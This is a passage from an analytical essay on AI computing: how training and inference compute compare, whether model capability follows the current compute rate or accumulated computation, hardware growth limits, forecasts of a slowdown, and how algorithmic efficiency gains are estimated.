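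The hardware estimates narrow this down a little. An average of 300 billion looks too high, because at 15% utilisation Google's tokens alone would require 2 million H100e. DeepMind had an estimated 1.6 million at the end of 2025, and also needed them for all its research. An average of 10 billion would require only 67,000 H100e, which seems low for a service of this size, but utilisation could be far below 15%.

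Token counts also introduce errors. They include the text that models read as well as the text they write, and a system that has stored its earlier work on a long document can skip most of the arithmetic when a user asks a second question about it. The formula then overstates the computation. It understates the computation for very long texts, because it omits the work of relating tokens to each other. These errors are probably smaller than the uncertainty about parameters, but they make it hard to compare two companies by their token volumes.

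### Whether training and inference can be added

The simplest reason to add training and inference together is that the same chips can do both. An H100 that spends an hour answering customers' questions can't spend that hour on training. For estimating how much hardware or electricity AI needs, or how much capacity a developer could move into a training run, it doesn't matter which of the two each chip is doing.

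Training and inference are also difficult to separate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task and then learns from those that succeeded. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generating them accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it trains on only one attempt in four, the share rises to 57%. This generation is technically inference, but it is part of the model's training compute.

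The writing takes an even larger share of the hardware, at least 80% of the chips for Reflection's Beam, largely because its utilisation is low. In the main text of their article, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for ordinary training. In their appendix, they assume only 1–10% for reinforcement learning.

Inference for customers can also become part of training, since developers can train the next model on answers the current one gave to paying customers. The European Commission tells developers to count the operations that generated non-public training data. Read literally, that would include the operations behind every customer conversation later used for training, though I doubt the Commission had this case in mind.

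The case against adding training and inference together in a cumulative total is that trained parameters last, while most answers do not. Economists count both consumption and investment in a country's output for the year, but only investment adds to its stock of machines and buildings. By the same logic, training and inference both belong in the rate of computation, but most inference doesn't belong in a total meant to represent accumulated progress.

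However, a model's parameters lose most of their value when a better model replaces it, and some inference output lasts. If 1% of the tokens Google processes were new text worth keeping, that would be 13 trillion tokens per month, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

A total that measured lasting results would have to weight each operation, and nobody has the data to choose the weights. OpenAI's total for 2025 is 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations if all inference is counted and 3.6 × 10²⁷ if 5% of it is, a difference smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation. The choice has a clearer effect on growth, because inference has been growing faster than R&D. OpenAI's total spending on computing rose 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, but its R&D spending rose about 1.8-fold. It therefore makes sense to report inference and R&D separately and add them only for questions about capacity.

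### A model that takes more operations to use than to train

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6 × P × D operations, and processing T tokens for users takes 2 × P × T. The two are equal when T = 3 × D, whatever the number of parameters, which companies keep secret. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has therefore used as much computation serving users as it did in training once it has processed 45 trillion tokens for them. In October 2025, OpenAI's API handled that many tokens in about five days and Google's products in about one day, although both companies spread their traffic over several models.

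A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning add another third to its training compute. For a year, users send and receive 2 trillion tokens per day, a bit less than a quarter of the traffic on OpenAI's API. Final training runs account for 10% of the operations the developer performed for R&D, all of which went into this model.

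| What the total includes | Operations | Days of use that take as many operations |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9 × 10²⁴ | 23 |
| Also synthetic data and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 30 |
| Also experiments and failed runs | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 300 |
| Also a year of use | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | |

The main run alone is below the EU's threshold, but the figure in the second row is above it. A year of use takes 16 times as many operations as the main run but only 1.2 times as many as the whole development. Total inference compute for this model therefore exceeds training compute after three weeks if "training" means only the main run, or after ten months if it means the whole development.

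The developer can also shift the balance of operations from use toward training by training a smaller model on more data. If it halves the parameters to 50 billion and doubles the training tokens to 30 trillion, the main run still takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but a year of use takes half as many. The sum of the two falls from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and users get almost the same service if the smaller model is nearly as good. Some developers go much further. The smallest model in the European Commission's list has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 for each parameter.

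## Whether model capability follows the rate or the total

A developer trains a new model on the chips it has at the time, usually over a few months. According to the rate claim, the capability of the best models therefore follows the hardware now installed. A run's training compute is

C = s × K × p × u × d,

where s is the share of the world's installed base, K, that works on the run, p is peak speed, u is utilisation and d is the duration in years. Epoch AI lists the Colossus 1 site at 100,000 H100e in September 2024. At 30% of its 16-bit peak, a site of that size performs about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The record for the largest single site has since doubled every seven months, and in May 2026 it stood at 760,000 H100e, enough for 2 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time.

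According to the claim that capability follows the total, a model's capability reflects everything developers have tried so far. They need a design, settings and training data before they can start a large run, and they find these through years of experiments on older chips. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending on computing in 2024. A company with a huge data centre but none of the findings from earlier experiments would probably train a poor model.

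### Cotra's anchors

In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much training compute a model would need to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, two of which are totals of computation.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and growing up takes 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), the total is 10²⁴ operations. The premise is that a machine that learns about as efficiently as a person could reach human ability with the same amount of computation.

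The evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. About 10²⁵ operations per second over a billion years gives a total on the order of 10⁴¹. The premise is that evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so engineers should be able to find it with a search of the same size, even if they don't understand what they are looking for. Cotra gave both anchors little weight, 5% for the lifetime anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor, and relied more on estimates based on the size of neural networks.

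The main objection to the lifetime anchor is that evolution had already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and the way it learns. The 10²⁴ operations leave out the computation in that evolutionary search, much as the training compute of a final run leaves out the experiments before it. The evolution anchor may be far too high because evolution selected for survival and offspring, not intelligence, and because very small animals such as worms did much of the computing. It may also be too low because it omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Another reason is that evolution may have been lucky on Earth, since people can only ask the question on a planet where the search succeeded. Both totals depend on how one converts the activity of neurons into operations, which is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

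By the central estimate, the world's total computation had reached about 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of September 2026. That is 340,000 times the lifetime anchor, but the total would have to grow another 300 billion times to reach the evolution anchor, which would take about 29 years at 2.5-fold growth per year.

Cotra compared both anchors with the training compute of one model. This makes sense for the lifetime anchor, and the largest training run with a published estimate used 500 times that amount. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times that amount in 2024 without transforming the world, so a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of that time. Evolution's total includes all the failed attempts, so its closest counterpart is the total computation performed by all AI worldwide. The present total is so far from both anchors that comparing it with them gives little indication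 of whether the next tenfold increase will matter.

### Why steady growth cannot decide between the claims

Under steady growth, total computation is T = R / ln g, where R is the computing rate and g its yearly growth factor. Taking logarithms gives

log T = log R − log(ln g).

The last term is constant as long as g is, so the logarithms of the rate and the total rise in parallel. If one of them predicts a model's test results, so does the other, with the same slope.

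The same is true of any compromise between the two claims. Suppose old computation loses its value over time, so that an operation counts half as much after one year and a quarter as much after two. The discounted total is then R / (ln g + ln 2), which also rises in proportion to R. We therefore can't tell from steady growth how quickly old computation loses its value.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots the computation OpenAI used for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025 alongside the time horizon of its models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, both series are approximately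 straight lines with nearly the same slope. OpenAI's total computation to date would have given a similar line.

We can tell the two claims apart only if growth changes, and even a large change may make little difference. If growth slows from 6-fold to 2.5-fold per year, the ratio of the total (T) to the rate (R) rises from 0.56 to 1.09 years, a factor of about two. Since compute and time horizon have grown at about the same pace, a factor of two in computation corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, or seven months of progress. That difference would build up over several years, and it is smaller than the factor of four by which estimates of total computation vary because of uncertainty about utilisation alone.

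### The surge of 2023 and the Capabilities Index

The largest recent change began when chip sales surged in 2023. The table below compares the last quarter of each year with the same quarter a year earlier, except in the last column, which compares year-end totals. The figures assume a one-quarter deployment lag and constant utilisation, and include a rough estimate for chips from before 2022.

| Year | Growth of quarterly chip sales | Growth of working hardware | Growth of total computation |
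|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Before the surge, hardware and total computation had both been growing roughly 2.3-fold per year, if Nvidia's chips were typical. Growth in working hardware sped up in 2023, but growth in total computation didn't until 2024. Progress should therefore have sped up somewhat earlier if capability follows the hardware than if it follows the total.

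Model capability began to improve faster in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best fit to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 is a line that rises by 8.3 points per year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year after that.

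The bend is probably real. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the data, a bent line did better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how strictly the test penalised the extra parameters. But the analysis uses only 17 record scores, and the 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The growth rates of sales, hardware and total computation all changed within those 17 months, so the date isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

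The size of the change also doesn't show whether progress followed hardware or the total. Suppose the Index rises by a fixed number of points whenever computation doubles. Growth of 2.3-fold per year means 1.2 doublings a year, 3.4-fold means 1.8 and 4.1-fold means 2. Progress should then have sped up by a factor of about 1.7 if it followed hardware, whose growth rose from 2.3-fold to 4.1-fold, and 1.5 if it followed the total, whose growth rose from 2.3-fold to 3.4-fold. Epoch AI found a factor of 1.85, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1 that includes both predictions.

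The method could also hide the most useful evidence. If capability follows the total, a surge in sales should speed up progress gradually, which a fit with one sharp bend can't show. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single break in its test.

### Reasoning models as the rival explanation

The acceleration may have had little to do with the amount of hardware. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning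 models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

On the fourth measure, a test called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. This suits the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. A general increase in computation would more plausibly have improved results on all four measures, so the pattern favours the rival explanation. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show an acceleration.

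In Epoch AI's newer data, from September 2026, the best score rose by 14 points per year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. But the others did not improve at a steady rate. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points, from 126.2 to 127.6, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 6.7 points in about six months, to 134.3 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reached 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but progress seems to have sped up before reasoning models existed.

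The LessWrong forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for the time horizon. In its analysis, the faster trend seems to have started in February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview, and includes several models that aren't reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's data to October 2024, more than half a year later, which fits the arrival of reasoning models well.

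The explanations also overlap. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, which the chips bought in 2023 and 2024 made practical. Epoch AI itself warns that reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer arrived within a few months of each other.

Later data are a little more informative. Growth in the world's working hardware slowed after 2024, yet the best score on the Index kept rising in a nearly straight line until June 2026. This counts against the simplest version of the rate claim, that capability follows the world's working hardware, but not against a version based on the leading developers' own hardware. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025.

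### GPT-5 and other models with less training compute

Cases where training compute and capability moved in opposite directions are more useful than parallel trends. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the Capabilities Index, 12 points more than GPT-4.5 had scored in February, although it probably took less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI started from a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to reason and follow instructions.

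Part of the 12 points comes from comparing a reasoning model with one that doesn't reason. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, 5 points more than GPT-4.5 scored two months later. GPT-5 may also use many more operations per answer when it reasons at length, which training compute doesn't include.

The case contradicts the idea that a better model needs more training compute, but it also shows how hardware limits a training run. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for its first training stage to continue the pattern. At 30% utilisation over 100 days, that would have taken about 390,000 H100e, as much as OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2024, so the company would have had to stop its experiments and switch off ChatGPT.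 Instead, it found a way to improve its models with less training compute, probably with the help of experiments that took far more computation than the final run.

Models with similar scores can differ in training compute by much more than the two OpenAI models do. Grok 4, from xAI, scored 146.9 in July 2025 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Four months later Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 146.1 with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many. Both compute estimates are rough, but not rough enough to explain a hundredfold difference. Moonshot could build on methods that others had developed and published, which supports the claim that capability follows total computation if the total includes the whole industry's.

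Grok 4 is evidence that capability follows the rate of computation. When xAI released it, Colossus 1 had been running for less than a year, and xAI had done far less total computation than OpenAI. Yet Grok 4 scored within a point of o3-pro, the highest-scoring model at the time. A developer's past computation evidently matters less than the chips it has now, because findings spread between companies through people and published papers.

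Training compute matters when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with largely the same methods at every size. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. The time horizon grew roughly as the 0.45th power of training compute, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models had slightly shorter horizons than this trend predicts, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text instead of giving the larger ones more.

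In these comparisons, the rate of computation determines how far a developer can take a given method, and past experiments determine which methods it has. The two claims are therefore compatible, but how much the rate and past experiments each contribute is an open question.

### A study of five decades

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) measures the contribution of computing over a much longer period. It estimates the stock of computing capital in the United States, in operations per second, from investment in computers, the price of computing power, and depreciation. Like K, this is an installed base, but it covers all computers, not only AI chips.

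To measure results, they use papers, patents, chess ratings, two well-known benchmarks and an index of their own. The index rises when a model beats the best previous result on one of 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, with more weight on those that attract many entries. They relate results, Y, to the computing stock, K, and the number of computer scientists, L, by

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

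where A stands for everything else that affects productivity. With this formula, doubling the computing stock raises results by only 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises them by 74%.

Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponent of 0.2 on the American research and development industry rather than fitting it to the history of AI. Pay makes up about 80% of the value that the industry adds, and in a competitive market the remaining 20% would equal the contribution of capital. With this exponent, results double every ten years if the stock doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same. Papers and patents also doubled about every ten years.

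Taking the exponent from outside the data is a strength, because the formula's slope was not fitted to the results. But the figure comes from the 2017 accounts of all research companies, and AI developers spend unusually large sums on computing. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers a weight of about 0.67 in improving algorithms, which leaves 0.33 for computing.

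The formula fits less well for benchmarks, which improved much faster than papers and patents. The authors' benchmark index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They suspect the poor fit comes from their assumption that AI accounts for a constant share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of American investment in computers in 2010 and 18% in 2022, so AI's share probably rose a lot. They also cite an estimate that the training compute of important models doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. If the AI computing stock had grown that fast, an exponent of 0.2 would make results double every 2.5 years, close to the observed rate.

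This fix replaces the stock of hardware with the training compute of single models, and the two can differ greatly. Developers can increase the size of their largest training runs faster than they add hardware, as they did before 2018. The better fit is therefore weak evidence that the stock of hardware is the right variable.

The study also faces a problem shared by every version of the rate claim. If both the computing stock and the number of researchers fell, the formula would predict worse results. Papers per year could fall, but the best result on a benchmark can't get worse, since the model that achieved it still exists. Douglas and Verstyuk note that they would have to explain such a period by a rise in productivity. It is more natural to read the formula as describing the flow of new results. Capability would then be the sum of that flow and follow something closer to a total, even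 though K is the input. Their data series mostly show steady growth, so the data can't distinguish the two readings.

### How long training can outgrow the hardware

For forecasts, the limits on a single run matter most. Training compute can grow faster than the installed base only if developers train for longer, use their chips better or give a larger share of their hardware to one run. Of these, the share can increase the most. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days needs about 194,000 H100e at 30% utilisation. That was 1.2% of the world's working hardware at the end of 2025, but 11% of OpenAI's.

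Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could keep increasing training compute 5-fold per year for another one or two years by raising this share, even if their hardware grew more slowly. OpenAI's figures are roughly consistent with this estimate. If its hardware grew 2.2-fold per year, the pace Epoch AI assumed then, such a run's share of the fleet would rise from 11% to 50% in less than two years. If its hardware grew 4-fold per year, as it did in 2025, the same rise would take almost seven years.

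Epoch AI expected hardware growth to slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so companies grow in steps and wait to see whether each step earns money. The wait gets longer as the investment grows.

| Main task | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | less than $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
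| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Overall, the lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth gave a computing stock worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The argument is weaker if investors can judge returns before a project is finished, or if builders move faster. xAI, for example, built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one to two years.

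So far the slowdown is hard to see. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The sites that Epoch AI lists as planned would raise the capacity of the largest site from 760,000 H100e in May 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. That is a doubling every eight or nine months instead of every seven, but companies could still announce or speed up other projects.

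The leading developers' hardware can also grow faster than the world's for a while if they take chips from other users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their hardware every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If four or five companies grew this fast, they would run out of other users' chips to take sooner.

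After that, their hardware couldn't grow faster than the world's. Sustaining 4-fold annual growth would then require the whole industry to increase its spending about 2.7-fold per year, even if chips became 49% more cost-effective each year. Starting from a trillion dollars in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, several percent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI makes the economy grow far faster. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, because developers can still train new models with the hardware they have.

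### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues estimate what slower growth would do to the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and experiments improve the algorithms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D computation, then

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth),

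with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that computation grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast then has AI systems completing half of all month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaching 80% of them seven years late. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Delays also grow if returns to computation diminish. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

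The starting point looks too low. The website Globaia reports that METR measured a time horizon of roughly 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in early 2028. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would therefore be too late to delay month-long tasks by four years, though it would still delay longer ones.

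The model also assumes that the supply of researchers doesn't limit progress. Including human researchers in the model changes little, since halving the growth of computation would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45%. But the assumption rules out AI systems doing so much of the research that progress speeds up without more hardware. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and cautioned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. If AI did cause this, the old relation between compute and capability may no longer hold.

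Because the model assumes that growth settles quickly at its new pace, it gives nearly the same forecast whether capability follows the rate or the total. The forecasts would differ more after a sharp slowdown. Suppose computation has grown 4-fold per year for a long time and growth suddenly drops to 1.4-fold, about what constant spending would buy. Over the next three years, the computing rate grows 2.7-fold and total computation 8-fold. A time horizon of 20 hours would then grow to 55 hours if it stays proportional to the rate, or to about 160 hours if it stays proportional to the total.

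## Whether better algorithms come from accumulated or current research

A developer whose hardware has stopped growing can still train better models if its researchers find better algorithms, which here include the design of the network, the training procedure and the choice of data. If better algorithms build on all the research done so far, this progress would slow gradually after experiments stopped growing. It could stall much sooner if they depend on the largest experiments a developer can currently run.

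### Effective compute

Effective compute is computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Efficiency doubles when developers need half as many operations to train a model of the same capability. If efficiency triples each year from 2024, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 counts as 9 × 10²⁶, because a developer with 2024 algorithms would have needed that many for the same result.

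*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, applies software improvements to all existing hardware but hardware improvements only to new chips. A developer that doubles its algorithmic efficiency therefore doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

The definition works best if an improvement saves the same share of operations in small and large training runs, but for some of the most important improvements, the share depends on the size of the run.

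### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

The usual estimate is that efficiency triples each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and separated the effect of better algorithms from that of larger models and more data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

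Prices give a similar figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study that divided the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices and found a gain of about threefold a year.

Estimates that include later stages of training are higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates of the yearly gain across the whole development process, 3.5-fold from Whitfill and colleagues and 10-fold from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Reasoning models could explain much of the difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models also take far more computation to use.

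MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, a gain of 16- to 60-fold per year for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached a given score with less training compute than any model before them. The line shows how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Matching a model is easier than training the first of its kind, because a follower can build on published methods, as Moonshot could with Kimi K2 Thinking, or train on a stronger model's answers.

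At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold per year when model size and the amount of data stay the same. That comparison leaves out any benefit that appears only in larger models.

A 1.6-fold yearly gain in efficiency compounds to 2.6-fold over two years, a 3-fold gain to 9-fold, and a 60-fold gain to 3,600-fold. Forecasters of the best models should probably use a figure between 3 and 10. MIRI's range is more relevant to how soon a small developer could match today's best models.

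### The growth equation and the research stock

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. For algorithms it is

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ,

where A is the quality of algorithms, measured as efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R here stands for current research effort, not the computing rate. Research effort combines the work of researchers with the computation they use for experiments.

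The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the speed of progress.

The exponent φ describes how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones. If φ is 0, a given effort adds the same amount to A however good the algorithms already are. If it is 1, a given effort adds the same percentage. If it is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help, but each equal percentage gain still takes more effort than the last. If it is negative, even the absolute gains shrink, because researchers have already found the easy improvements.

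For φ below 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A = [(1 − φ) × Z]^(1/(1 − φ)),

where Z is the sum of R^λ over all the time so far, plus a constant for the starting level. Z is the research stock. Current effort doesn't appear separately in the solution, so two developers with the same research stock have equally good algorithms even if one of them did most of its research years ago. The research stock resembles total computation, except that it leaves out computation that has nothing to do with research and includes the work of people.

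The equation assumes that old research keeps its full value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) notes that this is probably not quite true, since algorithms that suited GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4.

When research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A is λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues put this ratio at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. But steady growth isn't enough to determine λ and φ separately, because a λ of 1 with a φ of 0 fits it as well as a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.5.

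### If experiments stopped growing

Suppose research effort, R, has tripled every year for a long time. Over that period, A has doubled every 7.6 months. Then developers stop adding chips for experiments and stop hiring researchers, so R stays at its last level.

If λ is 1 and φ is 0, A is proportional to the research stock. By the same formula as for total computation, the stock when growth stops is R / ln 3, or 0.91 years of current effort. After that, it grows by R per year, so it takes 0.91 years to double, 1.8 years to double again, and 3.6 years to double a third time.

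| Doubling of A after effort stops growing | Time if λ = 1 and φ = 0 | Time if λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 months | 9 months |
| Second | 22 months | 13 months |
| Third | 44 months | 18 months |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. The two columns have the same history and roughly the same first few months after the stop, but three doublings take over six years in one and a little over three years in the other. If effort had kept growing, they would have taken less than two years.

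Efficiency keeps improving in both cases. In the first year without growth in effort, it improves 2.1-fold if φ is 0 and 2.4-fold if φ is 0.5. A forecaster who saw only that year's results could easily miss how much progress would slow in later years.

If the supply of chips stopped growing but the number of researchers kept tripling, the outcome would depend on how well people can make up for missing experiments. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues cite a weight of about two thirds on researchers. With that weight, research effort would still double each year, and A would double about every 11 months. Epoch AI warns that slower growth in hardware would mean fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new algorithms harder to discover.

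No such stop has happened yet, judging by Epoch AI's figures for spending on computing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How forecasting models use the equation

*GATE* uses the growth equation for software, with money as the input. Each year's spending on software research raises efficiency, and the gains shrink as efficiency approaches an upper limit that the user chooses. (GATE's φ is 1 − φ in the notation above.) A dollar has the same effect whether it pays for salaries or chips, so the model can't show what would happen if chips became scarce but researchers didn't.

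GATE accumulates two other inputs. The first is the stock of hardware, which grows with investment and shrinks by about 30% per year, a high rate given that chips mostly run at full speed until their owners retire them. The second is the largest training run, which GATE calculates by adding up all the effective compute ever used for training, as if developers kept training one model. Epoch AI justifies this by noting that the latest additions dominate the total when training budgets grow exponentially. But if budgets stopped growing, the largest run in GATE would still get bigger every year, while a real developer could only match that growth by training the same model for longer and longer. GATE therefore probably understates the effect of a freeze in hardware.

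The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI systems will automate AI research. It also accumulates research effort, but it calculates that effort from the coding that programmers or AI systems do for experiments, the computation the experiments use, and the research taste that affects each experiment's value. Research taste is skill at choosing what to test and interpreting the results.

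After AI systems take over programming, faster programming helps less and less because developers run short of computation for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it lets developers learn more from each experiment. In some of the model's simulations, AI research speeds up so much that superintelligence arrives within months of full automation. In others, progress stalls until developers get more compute.

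The AI Futures Project says only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The range of outcomes therefore mainly shows how much the results depend on those guesses.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

The competing view is that current computation limits algorithms directly. Some methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so researchers with small budgets may not notice them or gain much from using them.

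Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most replacements changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Together they reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, while multiplying their separate effects would predict a factor of 21.7.

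A further experiment compared LSTMs and modern transformers, the design that has dominated language models since 2017, at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the trend gives even an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

The other large improvement that depended on scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers first recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models, but later found that data should grow as fast as model size. At the scale of 2023, this change contributed another factor of 3.7.

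| Improvement | Gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. They still make up most of it if the estimated difference between the two networks' trends is off by 25% in either direction. However, the estimate extrapolates from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters to runs of about 10²² operations. The total is also smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found. Better data might explain part of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

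Part of what looks like progress in algorithms may be growth in computation. If developers discovered nothing new and only trained a larger version of the same modern transformer each year, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% per year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress would stop as soon as training runs stopped growing, no matter how much research had accumulated.

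Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, C) × C,

where C is training compute and min(A, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. If C is 10, raising A from 4 to 10 increases capability from 40 to 100, but raising it further to 50 adds nothing. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms and have no way to benefit from them until someone built a larger data centre.

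They also offer a less pessimistic explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected training runs to keep growing. If the amount of computation were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

The evidence is also stronger on using new algorithms than on discovering them. The transformer was already clearly better than the LSTM in tiny models, and Gundlach and colleagues found the widening gap with experiments far smaller than a modern training run. A researcher who knows what to compare can therefore detect some of these improvements with little compute. Small experiments would miss a method that does worse at small scale and better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example.

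Most plausibly, knowledge of algorithms accumulates, but its value depends on the size of the training runs developers can afford now. A single number for A combines the accumulated knowledge with its current value.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

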